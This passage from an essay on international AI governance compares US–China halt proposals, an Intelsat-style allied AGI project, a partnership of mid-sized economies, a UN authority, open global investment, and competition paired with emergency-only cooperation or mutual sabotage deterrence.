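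Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he imagines something closer to American–Soviet coordination in the Second World War than to a treaty that the parties sign before going home. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact. This arrangement would suit a ceiling that has to move every year, but it leaves open what happens when the officials disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A only half a deal because the plan describes in detail how governments would see and threaten each other's compute but has no real decision procedures. The MIRI draft is more complete on decision procedures, since it includes a Council and vetoes.

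The two governments may also disagree on terms. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at only 5–20%.

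Gan's economic model suggests that a pause could also become harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would progress faster and leave its rival less time to respond. In Gan's main example, cooperation stays worthwhile to both countries for 18.9 months, far short of Plan A's five years. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start. Gan assumes most of the inputs, so these figures are illustrations of the mechanism, not forecasts.

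Plan A would still make a secret breakout more dangerous, because it helps others to catch up. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Plan A's kill switches are meant to offset this by removing the compute added since the deal, so the danger depends largely on whether they would work.

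Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about the United States acting alone, because they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. If so, the invitation would have to follow fairly soon even under Kokotajlo's plan.

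### Extending the nuclear understanding

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests a much smaller agreement that could grow in the same way. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) starts from the 2024 understanding that humans must control nuclear weapons. Sun wants the United States and China to encourage other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt the principle, and then to promote it at the United Nations. The two countries could also extend it to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect, though he says they would first have to define which weapons those are.

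Sun's article also appears in a Tsinghua report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The report came out in June 2026, shortly after Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI.

This plan is attractive because other nuclear powers could adopt the principle without admitting inspectors or giving up any chips. Sun does not think a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is realistic anyway. But because the principle would require so little of these states, their agreement to it would be weak evidence that they would accept limits on training. Sun also does not name India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, which acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it. A US–Chinese agreement on AI would face a similar difficulty, since the states easiest to recruit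 may not be the ones that matter most.

### How long a halt by two powers would last

Scher and colleagues recognise that a halt by the United States and China alone would not hold. Without global enforcement, they expect the next closest country to catch up with the two powers "likely in a couple of years". They base this on how far other countries' models lag behind. They add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the frontier to superintelligence, so the first superintelligence might come a good deal later.

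Open-weight models could shorten the lead, because a third country could start from a downloaded Chinese model instead of its own best one. Scher and colleagues put the lag between the leading American and Chinese developers at around six months, and Gan takes the same figure from the AI Futures Project's 2026 work. A country outside the agreement might begin only about half a year behind the frontier, and the draft's limit on further training would not bind it.

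The newcomer would also need computers, and a few countries have large ones. If each of the 24,000 AI chips in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer matched an H100, the machine could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 hours at peak speed, and 10²⁶ in about seven weeks. Real training runs are slower, perhaps by half or more, but a single public machine could still go well beyond the MIRI limit.

Expertise might be less scarce than it seems. In the *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development*, a plan for a partnership of mid-sized economies, Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Many presumably work for American companies now, and a halt would give them a reason to go home. Abecassis and colleagues also judge that these countries could probably produce frontier models within a few years,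 but would need much more investment to keep up as the frontier advances, which it would not do during a halt.

Private developers might also relocate. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract them. Washington could withhold chips from an American company that moved abroad, but stopping the company's engineers from leaving would be harder.

On the other hand, followers learn much from leaders. In Gan's example, about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source of progress disappears as the gap closes. That is why a six-month lag takes 12 months to close. If the same ratio applied to a country two years behind, it would need four years to catch up. Once Chinese laboratories had stopped training stronger models, they would also have none to publish.

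A couple of years therefore seems a reasonable guess for a well-equipped country, or perhaps only about a year if it started from open weights. Either would be far too short for a halt meant to last decades. It might be enough time to recruit a handful of important states, but probably not to negotiate a treaty with all of them.

### The states that supply the chips

Some of those states would have to join almost immediately, because the two powers do not control the supply of chips. Besides TSMC in Taiwan, production depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest features of advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory these chips need, and Japan supplies important chemicals and equipment. Scher and colleagues want to begin enforcement against outsiders with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The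 United States and China could not apply those controls effectively if the other suppliers refused to cooperate.

Astral Codex Ten plays down this problem. It describes the other countries with relevant companies and factories as "client states kept on very short leashes", and says that including the rest of the world "isn't strictly necessary". 80,000 Hours describes a more cautious version of Plan A, in which the agreement eventually includes every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. The cautious version is more convincing, because a halt could reduce demand for these countries' products everywhere. The Netherlands and Japan gave in to American pressure to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, but those restrictions were aimed at China.

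If Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea took part, outsiders would find it very hard to obtain new advanced chips, but they would keep the ones they already have. Customs records suggest that about 18% of the compute added since 2022 is outside the United States and China. If that share holds for ChinaTalk's world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly 3.6 million are outside the two countries. American cloud companies own some of these chips, so Washington could apply the limits to those through the companies. It would need the host governments' cooperation for the rest.

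Taiwan would be the most awkward participant because Beijing would not want it to sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan instead declare itself bound by the agreement, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear watchdog, already visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States.

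The precedent only partly fits. Under Plan A, the United States and China would both send auditors to chip factories, so Taiwan might have to admit Chinese officials to its most valuable industrial sites. Taiwan would find an international inspection body easier to accept, but the technical body in the MIRI draft would answer to a Council on which China has a veto. Taiwan would want protection against misuse of the inspections, but China might object to any formal guarantee that treated Taiwan as an equal.

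### Rule by two states

Even states with no chip industry could object that the United States and China would be governing them, and they would have good grounds under the MIRI draft. A laboratory in Paris that wanted to train a model with more than 10²² operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site, and either could refuse. It would also have to give the technical body supervised access to all its training code and data, and that body would then share information about the run with Washington and Beijing. Because both governments would have rival developers at home, the laboratory might reasonably suspect that a refusal had little to do with safety.

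Other states would be worse off outside the agreement than in it. Scher and colleagues would deny non-members any AI chips that could, without supervision, contribute to superintelligence. Plan A is milder in tone, but Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries under it as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

A Council with only two members would be hard to reconcile with the way governments now talk about AI. In July 2026, the UN held what Brookings describes as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Xi has said AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country. By that standard, an arrangement between two countries would be only slightly better. Sun thinks the two countries' capabilities give them special responsibilities,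 but he explicitly denies that US–Chinese cooperation is meant to create a "G2", a group of two that runs the world. His denial suggests that the charge would be damaging, and a two-member Council would invite it.

Supporters of the two-power approach reply partly by proposing inducements for other states to join. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure. Plan A adds data centres on their territory, access to the new models and a share of the wealth that AI creates. These offers are worth more under Plan A, because AI continues to improve. Under a MIRI-style halt there would be less to share, since many of the permitted models are already free to download.

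They also offer states that join as ordinary parties the possibility of a later seat on the Council, but the draft sets no conditions that would entitle them to one. France or India might want a seat before signing, while they could still use their consent as leverage. The draft could partly address this concern by stating in advance which contributions or responsibilities would earn a vote.

If persuasion failed, the coalition could use sanctions, visa bans and export controls. Scher and colleagues would also allow unspecified further measures to disrupt the development of superintelligence. A small trading country would find it very hard to resist economic pressure from both powers at once. Such pressure would be less effective against Russia, which is already under heavy Western sanctions and has nuclear weapons. Using it against the Netherlands or South Korea could interrupt the chip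 supply that the coalition needs to control.

Scher and colleagues also reply, on more principled grounds, that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger people everywhere, so no state can treat building one as a purely domestic matter. They argue that, on the present course, one to ten people, probably at a private company, might control the technology. Most governments would have no say in that either, and an agreement between two states would at least restrain the companies. This is a good reason for other countries to want limits, but a much weaker reason to let only Washington and Beijing decide when to change them.

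## The case for a project shared by many states

Governments that object to rule by the United States and China could ask for a vote in a shared project to build advanced AI. Supporters of such a project disagree about who should belong to it. Some want the United States to lead a group of allies, some want mid-sized economies to build models without the United States or China, and others want a project or authority that every state can join. A vote would give a government much more influence in some of these arrangements than in others.

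### How Intelsat began

The US-led plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat as a precedent for AGI, alongside the more familiar Manhattan Project and the European physics laboratory CERN. Communications satellites had great strategic importance but mostly commercial uses, and Forethought expects the same of AGI.

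The United States could have built the satellite network alone. It had a large technical lead, and investors put $200 million into COMSAT, a private company set up under the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. COMSAT, which dates its start to 1 February 1963 (COMSAT 1978), ordered Intelsat's first satellite before any other country had signed up. The Kennedy administration still wanted partners because it hoped for a quick success in the space race and for influence in developing countries. It also feared that AT&T would otherwise build a network for rich countries only.

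Within a month of the Act, American officials decided not to negotiate through the UN because they thought the Soviet Union would delay the talks and developing countries would demand one vote each. They dealt mainly with the Europeans, but insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight because the Europeans bargained as a bloc. The agreement opened for signature in August 1964, two years after the Act. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969.

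Few governments negotiated the terms of the agreement, but any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join, and *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965) notes that all but four members of the UN belonged to the union. Nineteen countries attended the final conference, and 45 governments had signed when the signing period ended in February 1965. The latecomers had to accept rules others had written, including a limit on their votes.

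### What the American majority was worth

Each member's share of the votes matched its share of the costs, which the negotiators based on estimates of telephone traffic. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1% and its guaranteed minimum as 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent. Latecomers could receive up to 17% of the votes, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. That would have cut the American share from 60.1% to 49.9%, and the United States would have lost its majority.

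The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the American share as 61.0%, as does the 1965 journal note. A 17% cut leaves 50.6%, so the stated minimum is about right, and 60.1 is probably a mistake for 61.0.

| | Votes in 1964 | Votes if latecomers took all 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | 50.6% |
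| Britain, France and West Germany | 20.6% | 17.1% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| The other twelve founders | 9.9% | 8.2% |
| Later members | 0% | 17.0% |

The United States could pass ordinary decisions by itself. For fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so at least one European government had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points, exactly what the three countries had. The Europeans could then delay the choice of a satellite but not block it, at least until later members joined and diluted the three countries' votes. Nobody could pass an important decision against the United States, because all the other founders together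 had only 39% of the vote.

In exchange for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement, with 1 January 1970 as the target date. UN Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* records that the new agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, three years late. The old rules applied until then, so the delay suited the Americans. They could also have blocked the new agreement, since it needed the approval of members with two-thirds of the votes. They accepted it even though it capped their votes at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT.

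A leading state therefore promised to share power and did so, which is probably the most encouraging part of the precedent. But everyone involved had expected the American technical lead to shrink. The United States used its early control to decide what kind of satellite to use, the issue it cared about most, and gave up influence that was losing its value. A government that expected its lead in AI to grow would have much less reason to make such a promise or keep it.

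The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat but launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. The preamble to its founding agreement calls for cooperation based on "respect for the sovereignty and independence of states", which may be a criticism of Intelsat's American majority. Intersputnik stayed small. Soviet satellite technology lagged behind, and most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic. The United States could therefore leave its main rival outside without losing much. China is only about six months behind in AI and has strong reasons to want its own systems, so a Chinese rival to an American-led project would start from a much stronger position than Intersputnik did.

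Satellites were also easier to share because armed forces set up their own classified systems. As Forethought acknowledges, the military uses of AGI would be more important, and governments would be warier of giving partners the technology.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill adapted the design in a January 2026 note for Forethought, under the name "Intelsat for AGI". The nine founding members would be the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

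MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a short time. If nobody else were close, it could stop for a few months at a dangerous point without losing its lead. He would secure that lead with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that AGI would then arrive sooner, in exchange for more control over the final stages. This is a gamble, because if China kept up, the project would have brought the dangerous period forward without gaining the freedom to pause.

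The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that neither attack members nor train very large models without permission. Half of that 10% would be split equally among those countries and half by population. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

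Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could again pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the developer, setting limits on how the AI should behave, deploying a model and amending the treaty. The nine founders would together hold 67%, only a third of a percentage point more than required, so almost any founder could block a proposal that no country outside the group supported. But the United States would need only 14.7 percentage points from others, and these could come from countries in good standing and governments that had bought equity.

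Companies and individuals would get profits but no votes, which could give the United States much more control than a 52% share of the votes would. If they bought all of the 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points of equity that carry votes, or about 68%. Forethought's draft is also unclear about whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes, since some of it would go to countries that had not joined.

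| Equity that carries votes | Total points | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% |
| All but the 23% for sale, if companies and individuals buy it | 77 | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' equity | 67 | 77.6% |

With 67.5%, the United States could take even major decisions alone, including amending the treaty. It might have that share from the first day if the unsold 23% did not count. MacAskill's main text guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight. The draft treaty in his appendix omits this requirement. He warns that many of his specifics are surely wrong, but the allies would have no real power without this one, so they should insist on it.

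Small members could also be left without a seat on the board of governors, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get one. New Zealand, with the smallest economy of the nine, might not qualify. Intelsat let small members combine their shares to get a joint seat.

### Whether the allies could hold Washington to its word

Even a well-designed vote would matter little if the United States could take the finished AGI and ignore its partners. MacAskill therefore proposes to encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

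The weights would be hard to protect in this way. A data centre needs a working copy of a model to run it, and someone with physical control of the building might be able to extract that copy. MacAskill would split the weights only "if technically feasible". If the American government took a copy, it could run the model on private chips elsewhere in the country, where its partners would have no kill switch. The kill switches would be useful mainly before such a theft, and only if the partners noticed the danger in time. They would also create a new risk, since hackers who got into any of nine governments might be able to shut the project down.

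MacAskill thinks Washington might accept these limits because it would still control most decisions. It would also share the costs, attract foreign researchers and get priority in the supply of chips. The allies could add some pressure, for example by withholding Dutch lithography machines or banning American AI from their markets. He admits that governments today are far from making such threats, but thinks that could change if leaders believed superintelligence was close.

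The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, as Forethought's Intelsat study points out. That gives the allies a better chance of winning real safeguards. It could also slow the negotiations, because the Europeans accepted American terms quickly in the 1960s partly because they had little to bargain with.

The draft treaty also copies Intelsat's promise to renegotiate, with a deadline of five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. This timing is bad for the allies. In 1964 they could expect their bargaining position to improve over time, but a few years after AGI the United States might no longer need Dutch machines or Korean memory chips. The allies would do better to settle the permanent terms at the start, while they can still withhold supplies the United States needs.

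### Why China could join but not found

Forethought's plan invites China to join as an ordinary member. MacAskill does not make it a founder because he assumes the United States would refuse. He also leaves Taiwan off the list of founders, despite its importance for chips, to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could then apply as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the Olympics.

China would get very little influence for its money. Even if it bought the whole 23%, it would have less than the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. It would also have to give up training its largest models independently. If it refused, members would cut it off from trade in AI and related products, and MacAskill suggests that they might also agree not to supply it with chips. Beijing would probably see this as containment, even with a minority stake.

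MacAskill recognises that his project is less likely than a UN-led one to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. A US-led project could prevent a race among its own members, but it would do little to reassure China. Goldstein and Salib's fear of preventive war would still apply, perhaps more strongly, because China would face the combined resources of nine countries.

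### A partnership without either leading power

Mid-sized economies may not want to be junior partners in an American project. Abecassis and colleagues argued in November 2025 that without a shared project, such countries must choose between dependency and weakness. If they use American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy their data, raise prices or cut them off. If they don't, their companies and armed forces fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues think a shared project is the only affordable way to avoid both outcomes.

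The economic argument is that training is a fixed cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, so countries can split that cost and each print the copies they need. Sharing training therefore saves far more than sharing data centres for everyday use would.

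The partnership would have a few central sites, and appointed managers would run it without needing every government's consent for each decision. It wouldn't try to match American spending. Abecassis and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less money than the leaders. The partnership would concentrate on new methods and on making models reliable, which Abecassis and colleagues see as a gap in the market.

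Their claims about compute are plausible for a single model. They expected the European Union to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. If those chips only matched H100s, one site would need about four months at peak speed to perform 10²⁷ operations, or eight months at half speed. Staying at the frontier would be much harder. The five sites would have roughly as many chips in total as are planned for Colossus 2 in Tennessee and, on the same assumption, about a third of the compute that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Most of the European chips would also have to come from American companies, so the US government could still obstruct a project intended to reduce dependence on the United States.

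The cost estimates have held up less well, because American spending has roughly doubled since 2025. The European commitments that Abecassis and colleagues cite, over €20 billion across several years, equal only about 3% of the Carnegie Endowment's estimate of 2026 spending by the largest American companies.

Cost estimates for individual training runs differ even more. Abecassis and colleagues project $6.6 billion for the leading run in 2028, assuming costs keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, the leading run would cost about $38 billion in 2030. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, about 26 times as much. A partnership of rich countries could raise $38 billion without much trouble, but probably couldn't raise $1 trillion for a single run.

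One critic of the partnership estimates that a competitive project would cost about $500 billion over four years. Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could afford that together, but their finance ministries would have to borrow much of it for a product with no certain customers. They would probably refuse unless they already believed that AI would decide their countries' future.

Abecassis and colleagues arrived at their figure of 87 of the top 100 researchers by taking the most-cited people listed under "machine learning" on Google Scholar and counting everyone who came from or worked in a country other than the United States and China. A Canadian who had spent 20 years at Google in California would count. Citations also reward influential academic papers, many of them old, while engineers who publish little hold much of the knowledge of how to train a frontier model. The figure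 shows how many people might feel some tie to a bridge power, but it is weak evidence of how many would move.

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), published a month later, is gloomier. It finds that little of the top AI talent works in Europe, that European companies are 6–12 months behind the frontier, and that electricity costs significantly more there than in the United States. Negele and one of his co-authors also helped write the partnership proposal, so this assessment doesn't come from opponents of the idea.

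### Bargaining for access instead

Some critics think mid-sized economies should instead bargain for access to American models. These countries could build data centres quickly and rent them to American companies, on condition that their citizens got each new model as soon as Americans did. They would also keep industries that AI developers need, such as chipmaking equipment, memory and advanced manufacturing. Agreements with companies might survive a change in the US government's attitude, because the companies would lobby to protect their investments.

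This would cost far less than a frontier project and give the United States less reason to retaliate. A government that considers its own companies' best models too dangerous to sell freely is unlikely to help foreigners build an equivalent. It could refuse them chips, or deny their engineers the American coding tools that much AI development now depends on.

But bargaining also requires leverage, and Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe's main levers give it limited influence. This counts against both strategies, because the partnership would need the same levers to get chips. Bargaining still looks like the better first step, since data centres and factories are useful even if the talks fail. A shared project would be insurance for countries that expect to lose access eventually, and it might also help them bargain. Abecassis and colleagues think that even a partnership that missed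 the frontier would attract researchers and build expertise.

It is harder to say whether the partnership would make the world safer, because it would add a developer at or near the frontier without restraining the existing ones. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would attract researchers and push others to behave better. But they also urge members to hurry because latecomers risk lasting weakness, which closely resembles the reasoning of the countries already in the race. The partnership might do more for safety if its members used it to win a seat in US–Chinese negotiations and then argued for limits.

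### The argument from legitimacy

Neither of these groups would represent most of humanity. Supporters of a project open to all states usually argue that everyone would live with the consequences of superintelligence, so every government should have a say in whether and how anyone builds it. The nine founding countries in Intelsat for AGI have less than a tenth of the world's population. If about 190 countries divided 5% of the equity equally, each would get less than 0.03%, plus a share of another 5% based on population.

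MacAskill doesn't really dispute this. In the Forethought note he calls his list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. He ranks political feasibility first among his aims. This defense won't satisfy someone who thinks governments have no right to impose such a risk on people they don't represent, because a project can be feasible even if nobody should build it.

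Legitimacy may also have practical value, because governments are probably more willing to obey rules they helped write and to enforce them against companies at home. A rule that covered every state would also leave developers nowhere to move to avoid it. This is an advantage over a US–Chinese halt, which countries outside it might undo within a couple of years. But a state can join an organisation and cheat, so universal membership would help only if the organisation could detect violations and act on them.

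The shared risk of losing control of advanced AI gives governments a further reason to cooperate, even if they disagree about fairness. A joint project could let experts from many countries examine the most dangerous work.

### CERN and the problem of leaked weights

Supporters often describe a global project as a "CERN for AI". CERN's member states, most of them European, pay for physics equipment that none would build alone. Abecassis and colleagues suggest CERN's system of proportional contributions as a model for the partnership they propose. A global version could let poor countries take part for a small payment.

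The comparison with CERN works less well for secrecy, because CERN publishes its results and a rival state gains no sudden military advantage by reading them. A state or criminal group that obtained the weights of a dangerous model, however, could use it immediately. A project with staff from nearly 200 countries would also give intelligence services many chances to recruit or plant someone.

The risk of theft depends less on the number of members than on the number of people and sites with access to a working copy. A global project could keep its models at a few guarded sites and let members use them over the internet, as AI companies' customers do now. This would make theft harder, but members would depend on the countries that hosted the sites, which is the position the bridge powers want to escape. Giving every member the weights would protect them against exclusion but would make a leak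 almost certain.

### A UN authority

States could avoid much of this problem with a UN authority that licensed and inspected large training runs but built no models itself. It would need to know who was training what, but not to hold the weights. The difficulty would be enforcement. If the authority relied on the Security Council, the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France could veto any action against itself or an ally. Forethought cites possible stalemate in the Council as a reason to prefer a smaller coalition.

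The General Assembly has no veto, but the few states with large amounts of compute could easily be outvoted there and would probably ignore the result. American officials had a similar worry about satellites in 1962. The founders of Intelsat adopted the General Assembly's principle that satellite communications should be available to all nations without discrimination, but not the UN's voting rules. The 1973 agreement then combined an assembly where each country had one vote with a board whose seats depended on members' shares. A global AI authority could try the same compromise. States with many chips would have more influence over technical limits, and all members would vote on general policy.

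China officially wants the UN to have a central role in a fairer system of AI governance. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said so in September 2026, a few days after Xi's visit to Washington. He was answering a question about China's talks with the United States, which he also praised, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China evidently sees no need to choose between bilateral talks and the UN.

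This is only weak evidence that China would accept a strong UN authority. Beijing risks little by supporting the UN, since it has a veto in the Security Council and many friendly governments in the General Assembly. Guo also spoke about governance in general, and did not say that UN inspectors could visit Chinese data centres or that a UN project should replace DeepSeek.

A UN project that built AI itself would also have trouble raising money. The United States, which has most of the chips, would have to help pay for an organisation in which its rivals had votes. If the United States refused, the project would be in the same position as the bridge powers, but with more members to satisfy and probably more leaks.

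### Open global investment

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "open global investment" as an alternative to all of these projects. Companies would continue to develop AGI, and governments, funds and individuals around the world would buy shares in them. Any single country might hold up to about 20% of a company. The host government, most likely that of the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

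Bostrom prefers a company that foreigners can invest in, because courts and investors already know how to protect property, while a new international organisation would take time to set up and have no track record. This advantage matters most if AGI is close. Foreign shareholders would receive profits and a vote, whereas Intelsat for AGI would give private investors only profits. He also thinks ownership would be less unequal than in a purely American project, which would exclude about 96% of humanity, although people in poor countries could afford very few shares.

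Foreign shareholdings would do little to prevent a race. Bostrom accepts that China would probably keep its own programme, even if it invested heavily in American companies. Foreign shareholders would also have to rely on the host government to keep its promise when it was most tempted to break it. He suggests placing some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them in retaliation. He also raises the possibility of a mechanism that would let several parties jointly disable critical AI hardware remotely. Like MacAskill's kill switches, these measures would do little once the host government had copied the weights and was running them elsewhere. However, foreign governments could start buying shares in listed AI companies without waiting for the United States to sign a treaty.

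## The case for competing and cooperating only on emergencies

A joint laboratory, an agreed halt or a project shared with other states would each reduce the US lead in AI, and the US government has shown little interest in accepting that. It tries to stay ahead, restricts the chips China can buy, and talks to the Chinese government about dangers that neither side wants, such as AI agents that nobody can control or terrorists who use AI to make a biological weapon. China talks while it tries to catch up. Brundage and Werner recommended a "dual-track strategy" of this kind in 2025, although they hoped for commitments that each side could verify, which the two governments have not yet made.

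### The American case for staying ahead

Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, said in June 2026 that China getting ahead was the biggest AI risk to the United States (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). One possible reason is that if an American company builds the first model that is very good at finding software flaws, it can hold the model back while others repair their systems. Anthropic did something like this with its Mythos model, which it kept from public release so that hackers could not exploit it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A Chinese laboratory that got there first might publish the weights. If China is about six months behind, American defenders have that long to prepare, which is a real benefit if they use the time and nobody steals the model.

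A lead might also be useful in bargaining. China wants advanced chips, so Washington could offer them in exchange for safety commitments, and it would have less to offer once it had sold them. But Trump seems unwilling to make this trade, and China has no reason to make concessions for chips that Washington will never sell. After his November trip to China, Trump said he wanted to sell the country only "older chips" and would be happy to sell none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In his cabinet, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, favours chip sales, while Bessent is more hawkish.

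The leverage may not last either. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, and Bessent says they have ordered few because China is building its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is probably "many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump accepts that China will make its own chips if the United States won't sell it any.

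Another worry is that cooperation would strengthen a rival. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and even safety work can reveal sensitive information. Testers who check whether a model could help someone make a weapon have to learn how to draw out that ability, and a full account of their methods would help anyone who wanted the weapon. Bessent wants the two governments to exchange testing practices, so he apparently thinks this risk is manageable.

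Talks could also help China gain time, because a government that is behind can ask its rival to hold off new restrictions while they negotiate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". So far, though, talks haven't had this effect. Washington issued new chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

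The weakest part of the American case is the assumption that the lead will last. Brundage and Werner think export controls have only delayed the day when China has very powerful AI. They argue that ten times as much computing power produces much less than ten times the performance, so extra chips help the leader less and less. China can also build power plants faster than the United States, and they expect that it could build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much sooner if its leaders thought the Communist Party's survival depended on AI. They worry that this fear could also lead Beijing to neglect safety or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. On this view, the United States can compete but should also convince China that it won't use its lead to threaten the Party's rule.

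### The Chinese case against a freeze

Chinese officials say they want talks based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and they have reason to be wary of limits proposed by the country that is ahead in AI. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington wants to manage risks with China while keeping its technological advantage. The article also reports Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins". A Chinese official who heard that remark would struggle to see any American proposal as neutral.

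Whether a limit would lock in the American lead depends on what it restricts. The American stock of chips is roughly five times China's. If both countries stopped adding chips, that ratio would become permanent. If both agreed to grow at the same rate, the ratio would stay the same but the absolute gap would widen. After one doubling, it would grow from about 11.6 million H100-equivalents to 23.2 million.

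A common ceiling on what models can do would let China catch up with the United States, perhaps within a year or so, although the United States could still run about five times as many copies of its models. China should therefore prefer limits on models to limits on chips, and the United States should prefer the reverse. An agreement that covers only emergencies avoids this dispute, which is probably the main reason both governments can accept one.

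Asia Times reported before the September summit that many Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also expected further American restrictions to make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. American hawks suspect China of using talks to catch up, so people on each side think talks would mainly buy time for the other. As long as they do, neither government is likely to offer much.

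### Sabotage in place of a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals can restrain each other without signing an agreement. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked.

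Under this strategy, if a state learns, mostly through spying, that its rival is close to AI that would let the rival dominate everyone else, it damages the rival's project, at first covertly, perhaps by tampering with a training run. If that fails, it can openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyber weapons and, as a last resort, bomb them. Each state knows that the other would do this, so neither expects to gain from trying to become dominant. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is already roughly the situation, because large AI projects are vulnerable. To make it more stable, they want rivals to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and to build data centres away from cities.

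Goldstein and Salib fear the same attacks as a form of preventive war, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat alone to be enough to deter rivals.

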